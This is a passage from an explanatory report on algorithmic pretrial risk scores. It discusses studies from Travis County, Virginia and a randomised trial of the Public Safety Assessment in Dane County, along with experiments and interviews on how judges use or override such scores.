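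These are relative changes. Sloan and colleagues' 2018 working paper implies that about 63 percent of defendants had been getting non-financial bonds and about 35 percent had been staying in jail for more than two days. For every 1,000 people booked, about 40 more got a non-financial bond and about 30 fewer stayed in jail that long. A larger share of the new bonds led to release than in Kentucky, perhaps because the benefits in Travis County seem to have gone mainly to poor defendants, who could not have paid. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was weak evidence that nonviolent crime rose by about one percentage point.

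The county used the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial tool, which adds up points for age, missed court dates, previous jail terms, employment, housing and drug use. A pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, worked out the score and often recommended release or detention. A recommendation for release went to the judge, who could disregard it.

The study's method, a regression discontinuity in time, treats the starting date as a cut-off. In its simplest form it fits

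Y = β₀ + β₁A + β₂t + β₃(A × t) + ε

where Y is the outcome, t is the number of days since 14 January 2013 and A is 1 for bookings on or after that date. The terms with t draw a separate trend line on each side, and β₁ is the jump between the lines on the day itself. People arrested on 12 January should be much like people arrested on 15 January, and the county had not publicised the date, so nobody could have timed an arrest around it. Sloan and colleagues found no meaningful jump in defendants' age, record or charges.

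They also repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened. About 2 percent of these dates produced as large a jump in bonds as the real one, and about 4 percent produced as large a fall in detention. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out.

The method has two larger limits. First, it captures the effect of everything that began around the starting date, and judges and pretrial staff had training on the tool at about that time. The jump could come from the score, the officer's recommendation or a few weeks of attention to release. Second, the method is reliable only near the starting date. To follow the effect over time, Sloan and colleagues had to compare average rates in successive two-month periods, and other changes in the county could have influenced those rates.

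Advocates have given the score more credit than this evidence supports. Travis County was already releasing most people without payment before it had a risk assessment. Yet in testimony to state legislators, Texas Appleseed (2019), a public-interest group, attributed the county's release of about 59 percent of defendants on personal bond to the assessment, and contrasted that rate with 3 percent in Dallas County.

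### Two months and two years

The tick-box influenced Virginia's judges most in the first two years. Afterwards the difference in sentences at the cut-off shrank, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges diverted 45 to 50 percent of people with a ticked box in the early years, but 35 to 40 percent by 2017. Kentucky's judges had also drifted back to their earlier habits within a couple of years of House Bill 463.

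The contrast between two months and two years is partly due to how the studies measured change. Stevenson and Doleac pooled cases in two-year blocks, so they could not have detected a collapse after eight weeks. Sloan and colleagues tracked the overall rate of non-financial bonds, not whether judges treated people with low and high scores differently. In Virginia, the overall rates never changed, even while judges were using the tool. Travis County's judges may also have kept using the scores to choose whom to release after the overall rate returned to its old level.

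A rule change may also explain part of Virginia's decline. On 1 July 2004 the commission raised the cut-off by three points, so somewhat riskier people qualified for the tick. Judges who were willing to divert the original group might well have balked at the new one. The change came just as the tool's influence began to fade, but it can't explain a decline that continued for more than a decade.

Novelty and training probably explain much of the early response in both places. Judges may also have tried the scores and found them uninformative, which would be a reasonable conclusion about a tool with an AUC of 0.579. Other judges had their own motives, and Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports from interviews that judges used scores strategically. Virginia's tool may have lasted longer because it was part of a form that lawyers also used in plea negotiations,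 whereas Travis County's score was one more recommendation from pretrial staff.

Neither place gave judges a lasting reason to comply. In 2009, Virginia began to consider judges' adherence to the sentencing guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, but a judge could jail someone with a ticked box and still count as having followed the guidelines. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* shows that staff still complete the assessment for people convicted of drug and property offences.

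## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes the city of Madison, used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a random half of first hearings but not in the other half. This separated the effect of the score from other changes in the courts more cleanly than was possible in Kentucky, Virginia and Travis County, where researchers mostly had to compare one period with another. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

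The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) explains that the aim was to test whether the PSA improved judges' decisions, not to refine the formula. The PSA changed some bail decisions, but the final report found no effect on missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

### Even and odd case numbers

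*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the hearings. Each weekday afternoon, some 20 to 40 people appeared before a commissioner in a courtroom attached to the jail. Each hearing lasted three to seven minutes. A prosecutor and a public defender attended, and the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

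The commissioner mainly chose between a signature bond and cash bail. A signature bond named a sum that the county could claim if the person missed court, but the county rarely claimed it. Nobody used Wisconsin's procedure for detaining someone outright because it was too burdensome, so a commissioner who wanted to keep someone in jail set high cash bail.

County staff calculated the PSA for every case. For even-numbered cases, they gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record they were based on. For odd-numbered cases, the software blocked printing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose them, and the court usually announced the number aloud, so anyone present could notice a missing printout. The two groups were closely matched on race, sex, age, charges and scores.

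Without randomisation, it would have been hard to separate the PSA's effect from the effects of other changes in the county. The county had recently cut the typical wait between booking and first hearing from about 65 hours to 48. During the trial, it also stopped requiring everyone on release to take drug tests and began sending text reminders to everyone in its monitoring programme. These changes applied to both even- and odd-numbered cases.

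One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the failure-to-appear score and any recent missed court dates, then at pending cases, and then at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too coarse. He also gave less weight to the recommendation, because he suspected it came from a debate about community standards that people had not had enough time to prepare for.

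The printout could still settle a doubtful case. In a hearing reported by Madison365, a local news outlet, the prosecutor asked for $300 in cash bail and the public defender asked for a signature bond. The presiding official, Asmus, called it "a close call" and ordered the signature bond, in line with the PSA.

### Interim and final data

Most of the detailed analysis uses only the first year of the trial. This includes the paper by Imai and colleagues and the later *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, which appeared in 2025, after the final report.

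| Source | Hearings | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Greiner and colleagues, interim report | 2,262 from the first year | One year |
| Imai and colleagues; Ben-Michael and colleagues | 1,891 from the first year, one per person | One year |
| Danser and colleagues, final report | All 30 months | Two years |

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse about 40 percent of the enrolled cases and present their results as an illustration of a method, not as the trial's final findings.

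In the interim data, 69 percent of people whose cases had a printout got signature bonds, compared with 71 percent of those without one, a difference that chance could explain. But the difference varied with the new-arrest score. With the printout, people who scored 2 or 3 got signature bonds more often, and people who scored 4 to 6 got them less often. Among people with a violence flag, the share who got signature bonds was 15 percentage points lower with the printout, even though Hanson said he paid the flag little attention. Flagged people tend to have long records, so he may have been reacting to the rest of the printout.

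Greiner and colleagues also found that the variance of bail amounts was about half as large with the printout. Reformers had hoped for greater consistency, but this is weak evidence of it. Most people had no cash bail and one amount was a million dollars, so a few extreme cases could account for much of the difference.

### Comparing decisions when outcomes are missing

To judge whether the printout improved decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues define a correct decision as cash bail for people who would have a new arrest after a signature bond, and a signature bond for everyone else. Let Y(0) be 1 if the person would have a new arrest after a signature bond and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if the commissioner sets cash bail and 0 for a signature bond. The decision is correct when D equals Y(0).

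There are two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who is then arrested, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who did not need it. The overall measure of error is

R = P(Y(0) = 1, D = 0) + ℓ × P(Y(0) = 0, D = 1)

where ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary cash bail relative to a false negative. If ℓ is 1, R is simply the share of decisions that are wrong. Both terms are shares of all cases, whereas the false positive rate in the Broward dispute was a share only of people with no new arrest.

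The data show the first term directly but not the second, because nobody knows how people given cash bail would have behaved after a signature bond. This is the selective labels problem. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the change in the second term without knowing the term's size. The counts published by Imai and colleagues, scaled here to 1,000 hearings in each group, show how.

| Decision and result | Without printout | With printout |
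|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail, behaviour after a signature bond unknown | 252 | 256 |

Because the two groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would avoid arrest after a signature bond. Suppose that number is 700. In the group without the printout, 524 of these people got signature bonds, so the other 176 had unnecessary cash bail. In the group with the printout, 531 got signature bonds and 169 had unnecessary cash bail, which is seven fewer. The difference is seven for any assumed number, as long as it is the same in both groups.

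There were also 11 fewer false negatives, so in this sample the share of wrong decisions was just under 2 percentage points lower with the printout. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size, since a rough 95 percent confidence interval from these counts runs from about 9 percentage points fewer wrong decisions to about 6 points more. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data, adjusted for differences between cases, and found no significant change in either kind of error or in the total.

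The method makes no assumption about why the commissioner set cash bail for one person and not another, which is a large advantage over the New York simulation. It does assume that the printout affected people's behaviour only through the bail decision, and the interim report describes two practices that cast doubt on this. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, so people often knew about it. The pretrial services office also followed the printout's supervision recommendation in even-numbered cases but used its own judgement in odd-numbered ones, so the printout could change how often someone had to check in even if it did not change their bail. Behaviour differed so little between the groups that any such effects were probably small, but they could have distorted the estimates of error.

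### The commissioner, the printout and the recommendation alone

The commissioner departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the printout raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so it influenced decisions, but most of the disagreement remained. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at people recommended for cash bail and for signature bonds, and found no sign that the printout helped the commissioner override the recommendation in the right cases.

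The recommendation never decided a case automatically, but staff calculated one for every case, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the court had always followed it. Where the commissioner's decision matched the recommendation, both made the same mistakes, so the comparison depends on the cases in which they differed. If the recommendation was cash bail and the commissioner ordered a signature bond, the researchers could see whether the person was arrested. If the commissioner instead ordered cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond, they couldn't observe how the person would have behaved after a signature bond, and had to calculate a range from the best possible result to the worst. The recommendation was usually the harsher of the two when they differed, which helped to keep these ranges narrow.

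Following the recommendation every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail. The number of false negatives would not have been significantly different. Which system made better decisions therefore depends on ℓ:

- If an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as costly as a false negative, the commissioner did better.
- At lower values of ℓ, the data can't settle the matter.
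- At no value between 0.01 and 100 did the recommendation clearly do better.

The paper's abstract states that replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance", which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. When both kinds of mistake count equally, the algorithm's recommendations were significantly worse than the judge's decisions for non-white people, but not overall.

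This result may differ from the New York study's because Kleinberg and colleagues held either detention or missed court dates equal between the algorithm and the judges, while Dane County's framework recommended cash bail more often than the commissioner set it. A harsher rule tends to produce more unnecessary cash bail even if the scores it uses rank people well. The comparison therefore tests the county's policy as much as the PSA's predictions, and a more lenient framework using the same scores might have done better.

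Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for a simple rule about when to give the commissioner the printout. The best rule they found was to provide it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. Even this rule would have reduced wrong decisions by only about one percentage point compared with never providing the printout. Rambachan had also found that New York judges could gain most from an algorithm in extreme cases, but those cases included the safest defendants as well as the riskiest.

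The researchers also tested Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each person and asked it to recommend cash bail or release. Its recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner's decisions, overall and in every racial and gender group they examined, while its false negatives generally did not differ significantly from the commissioner's. The test covered only one older model, which did not have the police officer's account or the lawyers' arguments, so part of the commissioner's advantage may have come from better information.

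### Fair decisions and fair scores

In Broward County, both sides asked whether a score was fair. Imai and colleagues asked instead whether the commissioner's decisions were fair, and whether the printout made them more or less so. They used a standard called principal fairness, which compares people whom a decision would affect in the same way. It needs a second quantity, Y(1), which is 1 if the person would have a new arrest after the commissioner set cash bail. Y(0) and Y(1) together divide people into types:

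- Safe: no new arrest with either kind of bail.
- Preventable: a new arrest after a signature bond but not after cash bail.
- Risky: a new arrest with either kind of bail.

A fourth type, people who would be arrested only if they were given cash bail, is possible. For example, someone might lose a job while in jail and then steal. Analyses of this kind usually assume no such people exist.

Decisions satisfy principal fairness if people of the same type have the same chance of cash bail whatever their group:

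P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), group A) = P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), group B)

This condition doesn't include the score. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants are all safe, and a score flags 40 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones. If the commissioner sets cash bail for 20 people in each group, the decisions about safe people are fair even though the score's false positive rates are unequal. Now suppose a different score flags 20 people in each group. If the commissioner sets cash bail for all 20 flagged Black defendants but overrides half of the flags for white defendants, the decisions are unfair even though the score's false positive rates are equal.

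Principal fairness also avoids a problem with ordinary false positive rates. Some of the people whom ProPublica counted as false positives may have avoided arrest only because a court kept them in jail. A person's type describes what would happen under each possible decision, so the court's decision doesn't change it.

Nobody can observe a person's type, because each person gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues had to estimate types from recorded facts and assume that, among people with the same recorded facts, those who got cash bail did not differ from the rest in ways that also affected arrests. The commissioner knew things that were missing from the data, so the researchers also calculated how much their results would change if this assumption were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoided the assumption by using only Y(0), but their definition of a correct decision therefore ignores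 whether cash bail would do any good.

Imai and colleagues found that the printout had no substantial effect on racial differences in decisions but appeared to widen an existing difference between men and women. The shares of people with signature bonds below are calculated from the underlying counts and aren't adjusted for type.

| Group | People | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|---|
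| Non-white women | 154 | 79% | 92% |
| White women | 246 | 79% | 79% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 71% | 70% |
| White men | 757 | 76% | 73% |

Signature bonds rose from 79 to 84 percent for women as a whole and fell from 74 to 72 percent for men. All of the increase for women comes from the smallest group in the table, so it could easily be chance, and Imai and colleagues call their evidence only suggestive. If the effect is real, the formula alone doesn't explain the disparity, because sex is not one of the PSA's inputs.

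Greiner and colleagues measured fairness differently in the interim report. They treated everyone above a given cut-off score as if the PSA had predicted a new arrest, calculated the false positive rate for each racial group, and compared these rates with and without the printout. They found one significant difference by race for new arrests, at a low cut-off, and did not consider it meaningful.

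This measure uses scores and later arrests but not the bail decision. Staff scored every defendant, so apart from chance, the printout could affect the measure only by changing who was arrested again. If the printout had led the commissioner to set cash bail for many more Black defendants without affecting arrests, the measure would have stayed the same. A null result is therefore weak evidence that the printout did not affect how evenly the commissioner treated racial groups, and the counts of bail decisions are better evidence.

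### The final report

The final report confirmed that the printout moved decisions towards the recommendations. Danser and colleagues give the example of people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest.

| Decision for people with a score of 5 | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

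Nearly all the people who lost a signature bond because of the printout were given low cash bail instead. The increase in high cash bail was not statistically significant.

Across all scores, 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent of cases without it involved a new arrest, a difference that was not significant. The final report also found that the printout had no significant effect on violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

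Hanson had not expected this. In December 2019, before any results were available, a researcher asked him what he would say if the printout had no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail. He replied, "I'd be astonished." He had called the PSA the best tool he had, and believed it improved his decisions. If the county had relied on its commissioner's opinion, it would have concluded that the PSA was working.

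Danser and colleagues write that the PSA did no harm either, but their outcomes don't include the money people had to deposit. At a score of 5, about one person in nine had to deposit up to $500 because of the printout, while some people with lower scores no longer had to pay anything.

### Why outcomes did not change

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The results for new arrests were similar. The PSA seems to have worked better in some other places. A validation study in Fulton County, Georgia, which Advancing Pretrial lists among its research, found that failures rose with the scores.

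The weak pattern in Dane County could partly reflect the commissioner's own decisions. If he recognised the highest-risk people among those with high scores and set bail they could not pay, the high-scoring people who got out would have been lower-risk than high-scoring people as a whole. People who spent longer in jail also had less time to miss court or be arrested. Either effect would make the scores look less informative than they were.

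The other explanation is that bail rarely affects behaviour. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5 percent of people would miss court or be arrested again after a signature bond but not after cash bail. Imai and colleagues classify these cases as preventable. The other 95 percent would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided.

If that is right, the trial could hardly have detected an effect on arrests. Among 1,000 people with a new-arrest score of 5, the printout changed the decision from a signature bond to cash bail for about 130. If bail prevented new arrests for 5 percent of those 130 (six or seven people), the new-arrest rate would have fallen by about 0.65 percentage points. A trial would need more than 70,000 hearings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change that small. Dane County had about 2,200 eligible hearings in the first year,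 across all scores.

A better PSA would not necessarily solve this problem. The PSA predicts who will miss court or be arrested, not whose behaviour cash bail would change. A person who is certain to be arrested should get the highest score, but cash bail does nothing for public safety if the arrest would happen anyway. To get much benefit from cash bail, a court would have to identify the 5 percent who respond to it, and the developers did not design the PSA for that.

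The same point limits Ben-Michael and colleagues' definition of a correct decision, under which cash bail is correct for anyone who would be arrested after a signature bond. About a quarter of people in the trial were arrested again. If bail would prevent a new arrest for only about 5 percent of people in the trial, then roughly four in five of the cash bails that count as correct prevented no arrest.

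The 5 percent figure is less certain than the trial's main results because estimating it requires inferring how the same person would have behaved under two different decisions. As Ben-Michael and colleagues note, that generally takes stronger assumptions than randomisation alone. Albright's study of automatic release in Kentucky provides a partial check using different methods. Of the people who would avoid rearrest with cash bail, 4.6 percent would be rearrested without it, which is close to the Dane County estimate. Of those who would attend court with cash bail, 12 percent would miss court without it. The Kentucky defendants faced only minor charges, so the results need not match, but both suggest that cash bail does not change how most people behave.

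### Few decision-makers, and two more trials

Greiner and colleagues warned that the interim data could not rule out effects large enough to matter for policy. For missed court dates, they could not exclude a change of up to 3.5 percentage points in either direction. For average time in jail, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 10.5 fewer days to 2.9 more. The final report covered cases from two and a half times as many months, which makes its null results more informative.

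The other main weakness is that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, made most of the decisions, and more cases could not fix that. The trial is good evidence of how he used the PSA but much weaker evidence of how judges in general would use it. Kentucky's judges differed so widely in how often they followed the default that a trial with another judge might have had a very different result.

Having a single main commissioner may also have made the printout's effect look smaller. Hanson told the researchers that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing what it would have shown in odd-numbered cases, though he could not be sure because the staff had access to more records. He may also have seen the same person in an even-numbered case and later in an odd-numbered one, which is one reason to analyse only each person's first hearing. If he learned to weigh records as the PSA does,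 his decisions would have changed in both halves of the trial, and comparing the halves could not detect that change. The trial measured the effect of having a printout in a particular case, which could have been smaller than the effect of the county's decision to adopt the PSA.

The Access to Justice Lab began similar trials in two Iowa counties in 2018. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*, report that judges agreed with the recommendation in 58 percent of cases in Polk County and 83 percent in Linn County. These figures are hard to compare with Dane County's because agreement there was measured on a choice between two options, while Iowa judges chose among several levels of supervised release. Most of the disagreements in Polk County were about which level to use.

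The Iowa report also contains early figures on outcomes, which the researchers refused to endorse. The foundation that had paid for the PSA's development asked for a report in the trials' first year, when only about half of the cases had ended, and those were probably the simpler and less serious ones. In Polk County, people whose judges had the PSA spent less time in jail and had more new arrests. In Linn County, they spent more time in jail and had fewer new arrests, but neither difference was statistically significant.

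The Linn County trial assigned people instead of cases, so a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group. This prevents a judge from seeing someone's scores at one hearing and remembering them at a later one without the printout, although judges could still learn to guess other people's scores. Danser and colleagues plan to use the Lab's trials in other counties to test whether the PSA also sorts people poorly there and whether bail has as little effect on their behaviour.

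## How people read a score and why judges override it

The Dane County trial mostly tested how one commissioner responded to a printout. Other evidence on how people respond to scores comes from online experiments, interviews with judges and the records of a court where 62 judges used one instrument. People often read the same score differently for different defendants. When researchers tested judges' overrides, most of the judges did worse than the instrument, but a minority did better. In one child-protection agency, the combination of a score and staff judgment seems to have worked well.

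### Experiments with laypeople and judges

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people respond to a score differently depending on the defendant's race. They first built a score like those courts use, from data on 47,141 Black and white felony defendants whom courts in large counties had released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8 percent missed court or were arrested again. The model used age, type of offence, earlier missed court dates, prior arrests and prior convictions. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as that of COMPAS or the PSA, and it was well calibrated.

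In June 2018, 554 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each read short profiles of 25 defendants, which gave race and sex, and estimated each person's chance of missing court or being arrested. A randomly chosen group also saw the score. Each estimate earned up to eight cents, in proportion to

reward = 1 − (q − y)²

Here q is the estimate, and y is 1 if the defendant missed court or had a new arrest and 0 if not. Someone who believes the chance is p expects to lose p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. Participants therefore had a reason to state what they believed.

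Green and Chen measured the score's influence on estimates about each defendant as

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where r is the score, c is the average estimate from people who did not see it and t is the average from people who did. If people without the score say 30 percent, the score is 50 percent and people with the score say 40 percent, I is 0.5.

When the score raised participants' estimates, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants. In the example, if I is 0.5 for a white defendant, it would be about 0.63 for a Black defendant, and the average estimate would be about 43 percent instead of 40. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black. Both effects made the estimates less even-handed than the score itself.

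Seeing the score made participants more accurate, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in their review, but still less accurate than the score alone. The more confident participants were, the worse they tended to perform, and their ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to how accurate or fair it was.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes a later experiment that separated predicting risk from deciding what to do about it. A judge has to estimate a defendant's risk and then weigh it against the harm of detention. Supporters of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how the judge weighs it.

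Let q be the risk a person perceives and d(q) the chance that they detain someone with that perceived risk. With 0 for decisions made without the score and 1 for decisions made with it, the total change is

d₁(q₁) − d₀(q₀) = [d₀(q₁) − d₀(q₀)] + [d₁(q₁) − d₀(q₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of a changed risk estimate. The second is the effect of treating the same perceived risk differently, which supporters assume is zero.

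Green and Chen recruited 2,140 people in the United States, again through Mechanical Turk, to make simulated decisions about pretrial release and government loans for home improvements. The scores made people's predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk. In the loan decisions, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they granted by 8.3 percent.

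In the pretrial decisions, participants became more sensitive to differences in perceived risk when they saw a score. Suppose that without a score, people detain 30 percent of defendants whose risk they estimate at 30 percent, and 50 percent of those whose risk they estimate at 50 percent. If a score changes these detention rates to 25 and 55 percent, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points, although perceived risk has not changed. Detention then rises for a racial group with higher average perceived risk, relative to other groups. In the experiment, this shift raised the racial disparity in detention by only 1.9 percent.

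Green and Chen also describe an experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Adding a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. The experiment compared only decisions with and without the assessment, so it can't show whether the judges had changed their estimates of risk or how much importance they gave to risk.

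Laypeople may not behave like judges, who have specialised knowledge and a professional identity to protect. Green and Chen reply that judges are prone to many of the same biases, and that their 2019 results resemble what Albright found in Kentucky. Other research they cite suggests that experts use algorithmic forecasts less well than laypeople do, in which case experiments on laypeople would overestimate how well judges use them.

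Vignettes are unrealistic even when the participants are real judges, as in the study by Skeem and her colleagues. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants get a few tidy, relevant facts, whereas judges in court also have to weigh police reports, victims' statements and a good deal of irrelevant detail. A participant who gets a case wrong loses a few cents and doesn't have to worry about press coverage. The experiments show that a score can have these effects, but not how large they are in court.

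### What judges say they do

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. Each court used a different instrument. The judges usually used scores selectively, when doing so suited the case and the pressures they were under.

Time was one of those pressures. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said he normally looks for the reason behind a high score to see whether he agrees with it, but turns straight to the number when he has just run into court and hasn't read the file. Scores may therefore influence judges most when they have little time to check them. Judge Williams doubted the interview data behind her county's scores but found very high and very low scores useful.

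The law also requires judges to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they can. Many judges thought the scores misjudged particular cases. Judge Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a low score. Garcia ordered the defendant detained for having carried a gun with an extended magazine, which holds extra ammunition.

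In both cases she gave the current charge more weight than the score did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Kleinberg and colleagues found errors of this kind in New York. Judges there were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and often treated low-risk people as high-risk when the charge was serious. A judge could still reasonably detain someone with a low chance of arrest if the feared crime was a shooting, because a score for any new arrest doesn't reflect how serious the crime would be.

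Judges also worried about the public, especially in the two counties where they had to stand for re-election. One said a judge's "worst nightmare" is releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurts someone. Judge Hall admitted citing the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed, which fits Albright's theory that recommendations shield judges from blame. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges often began by saying that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from the score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and gave a brief reason.

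Esthappan concludes that judges selectively invoked scores to justify punitive decisions. The interviews are better evidence that judges used scores selectively than that they used them punitively, since Judge Hall used the score to resist a victim's demand to lock someone up. The interviews also can't show how often judges did any of this, because they record what judges chose to tell a researcher.

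Court records give some evidence that public scrutiny makes judges follow the tool more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, and the judges' decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

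Esthappan summarises fieldwork by the sociologist Angèle Christin in a southern courthouse where judges effectively ignored risk scores, which they saw as a threat to their professional skill and a way of monitoring them. Sociologists call this decoupling, meaning that an organisation formally adopts a practice while its members carry on as before.

In other courts, staff adjusted the information they entered until the instrument produced a score they considered right. This override happens before the judge sees the score, so the file would show only that the judge followed the tool. A validation study based on those records would partly test the staff's judgement.

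Judges generally report more agreement than these accounts suggest. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Both the accounts and the survey can be accurate, because most recommendations favour release, and judges may accept nearly all of those while rejecting many of the others.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

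Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A locally developed instrument scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with a new-arrest score of 6. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. The overall override rate was only 18 percent because the instrument recommended detention in 16 percent of cases.

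Judges paid some attention to the recommendations, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention. By law, the city's bail judges may consider only the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. Overrides that lead to more misconduct without freeing more people therefore fail by the legal standard.

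A judge might override an instrument because they want to release more people in general, or because they disagree about which people are risky. Only the second reason tests the judge's skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the instrument at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = M_J − M_A

M_J is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. M_A is what that rate would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with those with the lowest scores.

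Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 miss court or are arrested, a rate of 15 percent. If 10 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have missed court or been arrested, M_A is 12.5 percent and Δ, the difference between the two rates, is 2.5 points. The judge's choices were therefore worse than the instrument's. A judge who is more lenient than the recommendations but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero.

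Angelova and colleagues dealt with the selective labels problem by using the near-random assignment of judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. For everyone at or below a particular score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend line to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so for those groups the line did not have to extend far beyond the data.

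*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* estimates that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the instrument and 10 percent did better, and the 2025 journal version gives the same split. On average, the judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. For every 1,000 people released, about 159 missed court or had a new arrest, while about 135 would have if the court had used the instrument's ranking.

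Angelova and colleagues also estimated, with less certainty, that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if every defendant had been released. For both figures to be right, the rate among jailed defendants would have to be only about 9 percent, which would make them safer than the people the judges released.

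But the 14.7 percent figure has a standard error of one point. At the top of its 95 percent confidence interval, the rate for people in jail would be about 20 percent, which would mean the judges were detaining riskier people. The comparison with the instrument is more reliable. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the instrument when the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed nothing about the remaining defendants.

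Judges may also have had aims that the law doesn't allow, such as leniency toward young defendants, which could look like poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse, so the judges were not accepting more missed court dates in order to prevent serious crimes.

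These results look worse for judges than those from other places, but the methods differ. Rambachan estimated only the minimum share of New York judges who made systematic mistakes, and the Dane County recommendations may have compared badly with the commissioner's decisions because they were harsher. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed to remove differences in harshness, so they tested how well the instrument ranked defendants, not the city's policy about whom to detain.

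### What the better judges did differently

Luck does not fully explain the differences between judges. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in one half predicted performance in the other, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. They then divided the judges into two groups, placing a judge in the lower-skill group only if there was strong evidence that the judge did worse than the instrument. Some judges in the higher-skill group may therefore also have done worse than the instrument.

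Both groups overrode the instrument about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and recorded histories. A court that monitors only its override rate therefore can't tell whether overrides are helping. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill either, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the higher-skill group.

The groups differed in how they used information the instrument left out. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so the researchers could see most of what the judges had seen. The table compares judges' decisions about defendants with the same risk score.

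| Information in the report but not in the score | Does it predict misconduct? | Lower-skill judges, compared with higher-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
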